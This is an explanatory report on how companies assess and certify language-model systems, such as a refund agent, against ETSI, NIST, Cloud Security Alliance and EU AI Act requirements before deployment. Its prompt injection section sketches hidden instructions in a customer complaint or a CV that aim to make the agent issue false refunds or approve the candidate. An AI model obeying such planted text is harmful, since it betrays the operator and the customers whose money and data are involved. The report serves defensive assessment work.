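# Security assessment and certification of enterprise AI before deployment

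## Language-model systems in companies, security assessment and determinism

Security assessment of enterprise AI means gathering evidence, before a company deploys a system built around a language model, that an attacker cannot easily use the system to harm the company or its customers. The company's own security team usually asks for this evidence first. Auditors also ask for it, as do business customers whose data will pass through the system. Certification is one form of this evidence, in which an outside body examines the system, or the organisation behind it, and formally states that it meets published requirements.

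Security assessment methods developed around conventional software, which mostly does the same thing when given the same input. Language models often respond to the same input in different ways. Practitioners disagree about how much this matters. Some would extend companies' existing safeguards and audits, or certify how a company manages its AI. Others would test the AI itself, or use ordinary software around the model to set hard limits.

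### The parts of a deployment

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. On its own it can only produce text, but it becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to tools through which it can act, such as a mail account or a payment system. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a paper on verifying what agents have done, defines an agent as a probabilistic core, the language model, together with a set of authorised tools. The agent runs in a loop. At each step the core processes the record so far and either produces an answer or calls a tool, whose response is added to the record for the next step.

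In an invented but ordinary case, a retailer has a language-model support agent that reads customers' mail, looks up orders and issues refunds. A shopper writes that a kettle arrived cracked. Without any employee's involvement, the agent reads the message, finds in the order database that the kettle arrived nine days ago, checks this against the returns policy, instructs the payment tool to refund £35 and writes a polite reply.

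Besides the model, the system needs a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation ("refund damaged goods within 30 days, up to £100; pass everything else to a person"). Software also fetches documents, such as the returns policy or the shopper's earlier messages, and adds them to the model's input. Tools carry out actions such as refunds. A guardrail, a filter that is often itself a model, checks what goes into the language model or what comes out, and logs record what happened.

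Several companies usually supply these parts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, distinguishes five roles in its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). A model provider trains the model, an application provider builds the product that people use, and an AI customer uses it in its own business. A cloud provider supplies the underlying infrastructure, and an "orchestrated service provider" runs the platform that connects models to company systems. The retailer is an AI customer if it buys a finished support agent. If it builds one, it also takes on the application provider's duties.

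The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, goes part by part in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). Applied to the refund agent, its division of duties comes out roughly like this:

| Part | In the refund agent | Who answers for it if the retailer builds on a hosted platform | Who answers for it if the retailer buys a finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the mail, picks the next step | Model provider | Model provider |
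| System prompt | Refund policy and limits | Retailer | Application provider |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, earlier messages | Retailer and platform share it | Application provider |
| Tools | Mail, order database, payments | Retailer selects and configures; platform supplies connectors | Application provider |
| Guardrails | Filters on incoming mail and outgoing replies | Platform supplies basic ones; retailer adds its own | Application provider |
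| Logs | Record of each message, tool call and refund | Retailer decides how long to keep them; platform supplies the means | Same division |

CoSAI wants exactly one party to be accountable for each component, so that parties cannot blame each other after an incident. Its own scheme does not fully meet this goal, because it classifies the retrieved documents on a hosted platform as "shared". This is a problem because retrieved text is one of the main ways for an attacker's words to reach the model.

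The group examines an attack on a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolating its tenants from one another, and the application developer for the input checks and access rules that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying company is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access. This division may matter little to people outside these companies. When Air Canada's chatbot described a bereavement policy that the airline did not have, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer $812.02.

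### An ordinary review, from intake to launch

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) set out what an auditor should look for in a company that builds AI applications. They give a fair picture of a normal pre-deployment review when read in the order of a product's life cycle.

The assessment starts with an intake interview, in which a reviewer asks the engineering and security leads what kind of application they are building, how it fits together and which outside models it calls. The reviewer uses the answers to set the scope, which is the exact systems, model versions, tools and data that the assessment covers. For the refund agent, the scope would include one model version, the system prompt, the three tools and the order database. The reviewer also needs to know how much the agent does alone. On CoSAI's autonomy scale, which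 runs from 0 to 5, a refund agent is at level 2 if a clerk approves every payment and at level 4 if it pays by itself and passes only the exceptions to staff.

Next the team writes a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how and why. Shoppers may commit ordinary fraud by lying about broken kettles. A stranger may send the agent a message containing hidden instructions, or get it to reveal someone else's address.

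The next step is testing. Some tests are conventional, such as scans of the code and attempts to break into the web server. Others are adversarial tests, also called red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system break its security rules. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Interpreting this rate requires knowing how many tries the attacker had and what counted as a success. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for acceptance criteria at this stage, but its control on testing sets no threshold, so the retailer has to decide whether three successful attacks in a thousand is acceptable.

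The software then moves from development to test to production, and people in named roles sign off on each move. The refund agent's move to production would probably need approval from the head of security and, since money is involved, somebody from finance. Launch is usually gradual. In a canary release, the retailer sends the agent a small share of the mail, say one message in fifty, watches the results and keeps the ability to switch back. Staff tag the logs with the software version so that they can trace a wrong refund to the release that caused it.

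A retailer that buys its agent cannot leave all this to the seller, because the seller's auditor never saw the £100 limit that the retailer typed into the system prompt. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* includes a check that the customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits, and another that concerns the customer's own configuration.

Everything up to sign-off is a point-in-time assessment: it describes the system on one date or over one closed period.

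### Controls, attestation, certification and accreditation

A control is a specific safeguard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *security control* defines it as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. NIST's entry *security control and privacy control* gives a wider definition that includes policies, procedures and organisational structures. A refund cap in the payment software is a control, and so is a rule that a manager reviews the week's refunds every Friday. A framework is a published set of security requirements or recommendations that an organisation can adopt or an assessor can use to evaluate it.

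The terms for outside approval are more confusing, because two professions use them differently. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the international standards bodies' vocabulary, defines attestation broadly as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that requirements are fulfilled. An attestation is called a declaration when a supplier issues it about its own product and a certification when an independent third party issues it. In enterprise security, attestation usually has the narrower meaning that accountants give it, which is an accountant's or auditor's signed opinion on an organisation's description of its system and controls.

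The most common example is the SOC 2 report, which software companies show to prospective customers. According to the Journal of Accountancy in 2011, the report contains a description of the system, an assertion by management that the description is fair and the controls suitable, and the accountant's opinion on both. In the 2025 report of OneTrust, a compliance-software company, management selects the applicable criteria and states the controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on the description and on the design and operation of those controls. A good opinion on the refund agent's seller therefore covers only the controls that the seller chose to list, and it doesn't address hidden instructions in mail unless the list does.

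Certification is a formal statement by a certification body that an organisation, a system or an agent meets a standard. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. Accreditation is the approval of a certification body by a higher authority, which is usually the national accreditation body, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Accreditation is optional, so an unaccredited body can lawfully issue a certificate and may do careful work, but nobody independent has confirmed its competence.

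Frameworks also differ in whether they are binding. CoSAI sorts three well-known ones by function: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes outcomes to aim for, the standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how to run a management system for AI, and the EU AI Act sets legal obligations by level of risk. The NIST framework is guidance, and a company may use as much or as little of it as it likes. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard, but a company that wants the certificate has to meet its requirements, and ISO notes that some industries require certification by law or contract. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. The EU AI Act is law, and companies that break it face penalties.

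### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker may type the text directly into a chat window or, in the indirect form, plant it where the system will later read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it. An attacker could target the refund agent in the same way by submitting a complaint about a kettle that ends with a sentence in white type, stating that the limit no longer applies to this customer and instructing the agent to refund the last ten orders.

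Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they have no separate channel for commands. A model receives the operator's policy and the shopper's complaint as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can lower the risk by marking the untrusted part or training the model to give it less weight, but he thinks they may never be able to remove it.

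Another difficulty is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is also outside text that changes the agent's behaviour. On their account, whether such a change is a useful adjustment or an attack depends on where the text came from and how far it moves the task. The refund agent should act on "please send the money to my other card" in some cases and not in others, and it cannot tell which from the wording alone.

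### Sampling, and why behaviour is a matter of rates

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

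$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the refund agent has read a doubtful claim, and its next token will be "refund", "escalate" or "ask", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, it picks "refund" about 67% of the time, "escalate" 24% and "ask" 9%. At temperature 0.5, it picks "refund" about 87% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks "refund" every time. Lowering the temperature makes the agent more consistent but doesn't improve its judgment, so it will issue the refund every time even if the claim is false.

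A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input and state are the same. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write this as $s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$, where the present state $s_k$ and the input $x_k$ determine the next state. Setting a language model's temperature to zero removes random sampling but does not reliably make its output deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services still return varying answers at that setting. Mandl and colleagues attribute such differences to numerical effects and the way servers group requests into batches, among other conditions. The size of the differences has to be measured. Often the company using the model cannot choose the temperature anyway. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*,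 that model ignores any temperature a developer sends, and in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default value of 1.

Much of this variation is harmless, as when two runs of the refund agent word the apology differently but pay the same £35. Mandl and colleagues make this precise by identifying the properties of a result that later steps use and treating two results as equivalent when those properties match. For the refund agent, the properties would be the amount, the account that receives it and any personal data in the reply.

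Where runs differ on such properties, the answer to "does the agent refuse false claims?" is a rate, not a yes or no. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a gatekeeper that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and observe that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. The attacker can keep trying, since sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, independently of the others, then at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

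*SoK* (2025), a paper on how agents' permissions relate to the trust they deserve, makes the more drastic claim that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. It argues that conventional software runs fixed code, whereas an agent composes its steps as it goes. It equates predicting whether an agent will take a given sensitive action with the halting problem, for which no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But the halting problem also applies to ordinary programs, which companies assess every day, and an operator who caps the refund agent at twenty steps knows that it will stop. An assessor can also estimate how often an agent takes a sensitive action without being able to predict any single run. The paper's example is more convincing than this argument. An agent with permission to read mail can use that same permission to summarise meeting notes or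 to collect password-reset links.

### The four determinism assumptions

Conventional assessment relies on four assumptions that rarely need stating because conventional software mostly satisfies them. The payment form on the retailer's website is a useful comparison.

1. A test can be repeated with the same result. The form rejects an expired card today and will reject it again tomorrow, while the refund agent may refuse a false claim on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday.

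2. One pass stands for all runs. A tester who sees the form reject a negative amount can tick the box, since the same line of code handles that input every time. The refund agent may ignore a planted instruction once and obey it on the fortieth try.

3. The approved system is the running system. The form changes when the retailer releases new code, and a reviewer sees the release. The refund agent depends on a model that somebody else maintains and eventually withdraws: OpenAI has announced that it will shut down a version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025 on 1 April 2027, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* includes a list of breaking changes for developers who switch models.

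4. Instructions can be kept apart from data. Whatever a shopper types into the form's name field, a properly built form stores it as a name, whereas the refund agent reads the shopper's mail and the retailer's orders as one text.

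## What the frameworks require before deployment

The main published frameworks call for largely the same preparations before a company launches an AI system: a list of the system's parts, an analysis of possible attacks, checks on suppliers, limits on access, security tests, logs and a plan for incidents. The European standard, the American draft, the main industry control matrix and the EU's AI Act all leave the company to decide how many attacks to try and how many may succeed. Only the AI Act has the force of law, and its security rules cover "high-risk" systems, which probably do not include an ordinary refund agent.

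### The texts and whom they bind

The most compact set of requirements is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies. It has 13 principles, arranged from design to disposal, with a few provisions under each. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Most provisions state who has to act. A developer creates or adapts an AI system and a system operator deploys it, so a retailer that buys its refund agent is an operator, while one that builds its own is both developer and operator.

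The standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK. The code is voluntary, and the standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any of their own that conflicted with it, but that deadline did not apply to companies. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. A company has to follow the standard only if it has agreed to, for instance in a contract with a customer.

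In the United States, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes a security programme should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of software. For each outcome, they propose a priority from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational") and add separate remarks on securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. They describe the ranking as subjective and expect companies to adjust it.

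The profile is still a draft. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the draft uses "AI". NIST has also been developing AI overlays for SP 800-53, its detailed catalogue of controls. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

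The AI Controls Matrix is much longer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), released in June, cover 18 domains, from auditing to managing employees' devices. Each control is a short instruction, such as to carry out independent audits at least once a year, and the guidelines suggest how companies in different roles can comply. The matrix is voluntary too, although suppliers that want to join the Alliance's STAR for AI programme must be assessed against it.

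Two further collections describe weaknesses and attacks but impose no duties. OWASP, a non-profit software security group, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first, and a similar list for agents. Its AI Security Verification Standard turns such risks into statements that a reviewer can check. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures. The other frameworks draw on both. ETSI cites OWASP under ten of its 13 principles and ATLAS under five, and Megas and colleagues cite individual entries from both throughout their tables.

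### Ten common requirements

The table compares the ETSI standard, the NIST draft and the AI Act on ten requirements that recur across the frameworks. The NIST profile is voluntary, so its column gives the priority the draft proposes for securing AI systems. The last column gives the duties for high-risk systems in the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, including those outside Article 15.

| Requirement | ETSI | Megas and colleagues (NIST draft) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
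|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Requires, including connections between parts | Recommends: priority 2 for software, 1 for data | Omits as such; requires technical documentation of the system's components |
| Threat model | Requires threat analysis; recommends regular reviews | Recommends: priority 1 | Requires a risk management system |
| Supply-chain checks | Requires | Recommends: priority 1 for risks from suppliers | Requires written terms with suppliers of components |
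| Data protection | Requires | Recommends: priority 1 for stored data and data in use | Requires data governance and, where appropriate, defences against leaks |
| Access rights | Requires the fewest permissions that the system needs | Recommends: priority 1 | Omits specific rules; requires resistance to unauthorised outsiders |
| Adversarial testing | Requires security testing; recommends independent testers | Recommends: priority 3 | Requires testing, but does not specify adversarial testing |
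| Logging | Requires | Recommends: priority 1 | Requires automatic logs |
| Human approval | Recommends the means for human oversight | Recommends a responsible person: priority 3 | Requires human oversight, but not approval of each action |
| Incident response | Requires a tested plan | Recommends: priority 3 for the plan | Requires reports of serious incidents to authorities |
| Recorded launch decision | Omits; requires a documented assessment before the decision to build | Omits | Requires a signed declaration of conformity |

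The AI Controls Matrix has no column because the Cloud Security Alliance words its controls as commands, without a distinction between "shall" and "should".

The table omits large differences in detail. A retailer could meet most of the requirements with unread policy documents, or with records that an outsider can check against the running system.

### What evidence would satisfy them for the refund agent

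For the inventory, the retailer could list the model version, system prompt, guardrail, order database, and mail and payment tools, plus the connections between them. An auditor would compare this list with what runs in the retailer's cloud account. AI features inside other products are easy to miss. Megas and colleagues note that AI is increasingly part of existing systems, which makes it harder to keep an inventory current. For example, the retailer's mail service might already have a summarising feature that reads the same complaints as the agent.

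The threat model needs more care, because the standard's own examples do not fit the refund agent well. ETSI recommends that threat models address AI-specific attacks and gives three examples:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data
- model inversion, in which an attacker works out sensitive training data from a model's answers
- membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data.

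All of these concern training, which the retailer does not do. The standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in its provisions. A more general provision covers it by requiring systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which the standard defines as specially crafted inputs that cause errors or unintended outcomes. But a team that worked through only the three examples would miss the complaint with hidden text. The OWASP list is a better starting point for this retailer. It includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires.

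ETSI also requires developers and operators to repeat threat modelling when they add or change a setting, so raising the refund limit from £100 to £200 should produce a dated revision. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell the operator, and the operator must tell end-users, including consumers. Prompt injection is such a threat. Read literally, this provision would require the retailer to warn shoppers that hidden instructions in a message might still work on the agent, which few retailers are likely to do voluntarily.

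A supplier's certificate is weak evidence on its own. The Cloud Security Alliance advises AI customers to obtain the provider's audit report, look for gaps that matter to their own use, raise concerns and track whether the provider fixes the critical findings. For the refund agent, the retailer might find that the seller's audit covered the chat product but not the payment connector. A short note recording this gap and the seller's answer would be more useful than the report alone.

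ETSI goes further and requires both developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. This is one of the standard's most useful provisions because it gives the retailer results for the model version it will deploy. Another provision requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a file, for the model components they hand over. A company that downloads a model can use the hash to check that nobody has altered the file. A retailer that uses a hosted model never receives the file, so it can't make this check and has to trust the provider about which version is running.

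An agent can reveal whatever it can read, so data protection is closely tied to access rights. Megas and colleagues compare two retrieval services. One runs structured queries on a database, so its designers can tightly control what it returns. The other uses AI to search by meaning, which makes its output harder to control. The refund agent could use either. A tool that accepts an order number, checks that the order belongs to the sender and returns only that order is easy to assess. A tool that searches all past correspondence for "similar complaints" could return another shopper's address. For the first tool, the retailer can show an auditor the permission settings and a failed attempt to fetch somebody else's order. For the second, the retailer would also need to show how the tool filters by customer before passing anything to the model.

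ETSI also requires companies to apply checks and "sanitisation" to data and inputs, which includes removing malicious content. This step is familiar and fairly reliable for a web form, but much less reliable for the refund agent, because a filter may catch known phrases and miss a polite sentence with the same effect. The provision carries over the assumption that software can separate instructions from data. An auditor should therefore accept a sanitising filter as one of several controls, but not as proof that the agent will ignore instructions in a complaint.

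On access, the draft profile recommends giving an AI system its own identity and credentials so that staff can trace each action to it. The evidence would be an account that only the agent uses, with permission to read orders and issue refunds but not to change a customer's bank details. If the agent works through a store manager's account instead, the logs will not show whether the agent or the manager issued a refund.

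Logs matter more for an agent than for a payment form because an engineer may be unable to reproduce the agent's failure, and the log may be the only reliable record of it. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions and recommends that developers log changes to system prompts. The NIST draft adds to the list detection thresholds and other settings in use when the model answered. An auditor can test the logs by picking ten refunds at random and asking the retailer to trace each one from the incoming mail to the payment, with the model version and system prompt in use at the time.

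The frameworks are vaguer about human approval. ETSI only recommends building in the means for human oversight, but a company that relies on oversight to control a risk must design, verify and maintain technical measures that support it. Suppose the retailer's threat model relies on a clerk to approve every refund above £100. The retailer should be able to show that the payment software rejects a £150 refund without a recorded approval, since an instruction in the staff handbook would not be enough. Better still, it could add some false claims to the clerks' queue and count how many they catch, because a clerk who approves 300 refunds a day may stop reading the claims.

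ETSI requires companies to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan, and to publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability. It also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. Megas and colleagues point out that going back to an earlier version of a model will not help if that version has the same weakness, and that building a resistant version may be difficult. This is probably the case with prompt injection. They also suggest reducing the model's access to data, tools or networks, which is more practical here. The retailer could run a drill in which staff cut off the agent's access to the payment tool while mail continues to reach human staff. A record of how long this took would be good evidence.

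The record of the launch decision needs only a page or two. It should state the exact scope, the test results, the known weaknesses, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after companies apply controls, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it. But ETSI's only provision on a documented decision applies at the start of the project, when the company is deciding whether to create the system and has no test results to consider.

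### What each text specifies for adversarial testing

Adversarial testing is the most direct way to find out whether an attacker can get a false refund out of the agent, but the frameworks describe it in the least detail.

| Text | Who tests | When | Number of attempts | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Developer and operator; independent testers recommended | Before release and before deployment; recommended again after major updates | None given | None given |
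| Megas and colleagues (NIST draft) | Not specified, but some testing with suppliers | No interval given | None given | None given |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Qualified independent assessors | At least annually and after significant changes | Left to the assessor's method | The company's own acceptance criteria, with no threshold |
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | Not specified | Regularly, with no interval given | None given | None given |
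| MITRE ATLAS | Not specified | Not specified | None given | None given |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | During development as appropriate, and always before the system goes on the market or into service | None given | Metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance |

ETSI has the clearest rule on who must test. The operator must do so before deployment, with the developer's support, so a retailer cannot simply rely on the seller's results. ETSI recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant technical skills. The provisions refer only to "security testing" in general, so a company that scanned its web server for known flaws but never sent the agent a hostile message could argue that it had complied, although this would be hard to reconcile with the separate requirement to withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI has a companion specification on assessing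 conformance, TS 104 216, but the standard itself contains no figure that an assessor could use.

In the NIST draft, Megas and colleagues put learning from security tests and exercises at priority 3 ("foundational") for securing AI systems, and remark that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The ranking is odd because their account of AI risk seems to make testing urgent. They write that AI output is unpredictable, so companies may have to calculate AI risks differently from those of other software, and that even a small change to an AI system may introduce risks that can only be discovered by making the change and testing the result. They do mention AI red teaming as a source of improvements and stress that "foundational" does not mean low priority, but a security team with a limited budget would still read the ranking as a reason to do other things first.

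The draft's column on AI for cyber defence gives more specific advice. It recommends adversarial testing before a company adopts a third-party AI product, and "evaluation gates" that block deployment if safety or quality drops. It also suggests requiring human approval or policy checks before an AI system changes a network or uses its privileges. None of this advice is specific to defence tools, so a retailer that reads only the column on securing AI would miss some of the most useful suggestions in the document. The next draft could easily fix this.

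Only the Cloud Security Alliance sets a fixed interval. Its control calls for independent assessments at least annually, and the guidelines include adversarial testing "where applicable". A system's model may change several times in a year, so the rule about significant changes is more important than the annual one. The guidelines list new model deployments among the events that can trigger an assessment, and suggest follow-up red teaming to confirm that a fix has worked. These duties fall mainly on the companies that supply AI. The guidelines advise customers to review the supplier's assessment, which will not cover the retailer's own system prompt and refund limit.

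OWASP and ATLAS give testers a range of attacks to try. A tester can take OWASP's entry on prompt injection, write twenty versions of a complaint that contain hidden instructions, and then use ATLAS to look for attack routes that the retailer has not considered. But testing one example of every technique does not show how often each attack works, because an agent may resist a message the first time and fail when the attacker sends it again.

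ETSI's requirement to test before deployment leaves a lot of room for variation. In a hypothetical case, one retailer sends its agent 20 hostile messages once each, and none succeeds. Another sends 200 different messages ten times each, and 6 of the 2,000 attempts lead to a false refund. Both can truthfully say they did the required testing. The first has the better-looking result, but the second knows much more about its agent and has six failures to investigate. A customer told only that an agent "passed adversarial testing" cannot tell which kind of company it is dealing with.

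There are good reasons for a general standard not to set a numerical pass mark. The ETSI text has to cover image classifiers as well as payment agents, and one successful attack in a thousand may be tolerable for a shopping chatbot but not for an agent that sends money. Attacks also change quickly, so a fixed set of 500 test messages would soon be out of date, and suppliers could tune their systems to pass it. These reasons are much weaker as arguments against disclosure. A framework could require each company to report how many attacks it attempted, how many times it repeated each one and what it counted as a success, without setting limits on any of them. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, puts more weight on testing the agent itself.

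The AI Act comes closest to allowing for test results that are rates. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers choose the thresholds themselves, but they must do so before testing. Otherwise, a provider that had seen 6 failures in 2,000 would be tempted to decide that 10 was acceptable.

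### The EU AI Act's dates, conformity route and missing standard

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Prompt injection also lets an outsider alter a system's outputs, though the article does not mention it by name.

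The article gives no figure for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. The word "consistently" is also hard to apply to a language model. If an agent wrongly pays one false claim in fifty every week, its failure rate is consistent, but two shoppers who send the same false claim may get different answers. A provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether such a system complies.

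This question will not arise for most retailers' refund agents. The Act's high-risk category mainly covers systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to education, and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Answering customer complaints falls under neither. If a retailer adapted the same agent to sort job applications, though, the system would probably be high-risk, and Article 15 would cover attacks such as instructions hidden in a CV.

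Even then, the duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A company that launches a recruitment agent in early 2027 will therefore launch before Article 15 takes effect, though a careful customer may still ask for the evidence.

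For most of the listed purposes, the Act relies on the provider's own assessment. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, and no outside body has to examine the system. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, particularly when the provider has not fully applied the relevant official standards. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure for the product, which may also involve a notified body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Whether a new model version counts as one will often be a matter of judgement, and under self-assessment the provider makes that judgement first.

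Official standards are meant to make the AI Act's requirements more concrete. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, took on the cybersecurity standard for Article 15, prEN 18282. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, and delays to the standards were one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

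The ETSI standard does not fill this gap, because following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It refers to the Act to explain how the roles in the two documents correspond. A provider may use the standard as a sensible list of precautions, and the Act does not stop a provider from declaring conformity without a harmonised standard. The provider must then justify its choice of tests and thresholds if a regulator asks.

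## First view: extend existing security controls and audits to AI

Companies have spent decades securing software and paying outsiders to check the work. The first view is that they should use the same controls and auditors for AI, with some additions, rather than build a separate system of assurance. Its supporters accept that language models behave unpredictably, but they point out that most of an AI system is ordinary software and think auditors can examine the safeguards around the model.

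This works well for much of the refund agent but badly where the safeguard is a model or an instruction to a model, because auditing standards let an auditor test an automated control once and then rely on it until somebody changes it.

### The case for using what exists

Stealing a password or exploiting an unpatched server is an easier way to get the retailer's customer data than attacking its language model. In Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, attackers first got in with stolen or misused credentials in 22% of cases, through software flaws in 20% and by phishing in about 16%. These figures suggest that a retailer that spent its whole security budget on attacking its own model would still be vulnerable to these common methods. They are a weak guide to how AI agents will fail, though, because few of the companies involved had an agent that could move money.

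AI products have the same ordinary security weaknesses as other software. In 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a system that uses a chatbot to screen applicants for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. They got into an administrator's account by typing "123456" as both the user name and the password. They could then open other applicants' records, as many as 64 million of them, by changing a number in a web request. Neither flaw involved the language model, and a competent review of passwords and access rights would probably have found both.

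In *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page about its project to adapt existing controls to AI, NIST argues that the security of an AI system depends heavily on the infrastructure it runs on. Many organisations already have controls for that infrastructure and a process for assessing them, so NIST wants to manage AI risks with "methods similar to those required for any type of software".

Another argument for extending existing audits is cost. The seller of a refund agent can pay for one audit and show the report to hundreds of customers, whose purchasing teams already know how to read it. A separate AI audit would repeat many of the same checks on passwords, backups and staff departures. It would also need assessors with agreed methods and professional rules, which accountants already have.

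### How a SOC 2 examination works

The main audit report of this kind in the United States is SOC 2. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the criteria, and licensed accounting firms do the examinations under its attestation standards. Sellers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but the Control Institute's glossary entry *Attestation Standards* points out that the result is an attestation, not a certification. Suppose the company that sells the refund agent wants such a report.

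The seller first decides which of the five categories of trust services criteria to include: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The consultancy Tevora (2026) explains that security is the base and the other four are optional. Processing integrity concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Although the seller can leave it out, this category comes closest to covering whether the agent pays the right refunds.

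Management then writes a description of the system, including its software, people, data and procedures, and the outside suppliers the service depends on. Management can include each supplier's controls in the examination or "carve out" the supplier, in which case the report names the supplier's service but doesn't cover its controls, which are left to a separate audit. Sellers usually carve out large cloud companies, and a seller that rents its language model will probably carve out the model provider too. The description also lists controls that customers have to operate themselves. For the refund agent, customers might have to set the refund limit.

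Next, management matches its controls to the criteria. One criterion covers changes to software, and the seller might meet it by requiring a second engineer to approve every change to the system prompt.

A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. A new company often starts with Type 1 because it has no history to examine. Type 2 is much more useful to a buyer because the existence of a new rule is weak evidence that engineers follow it under pressure.

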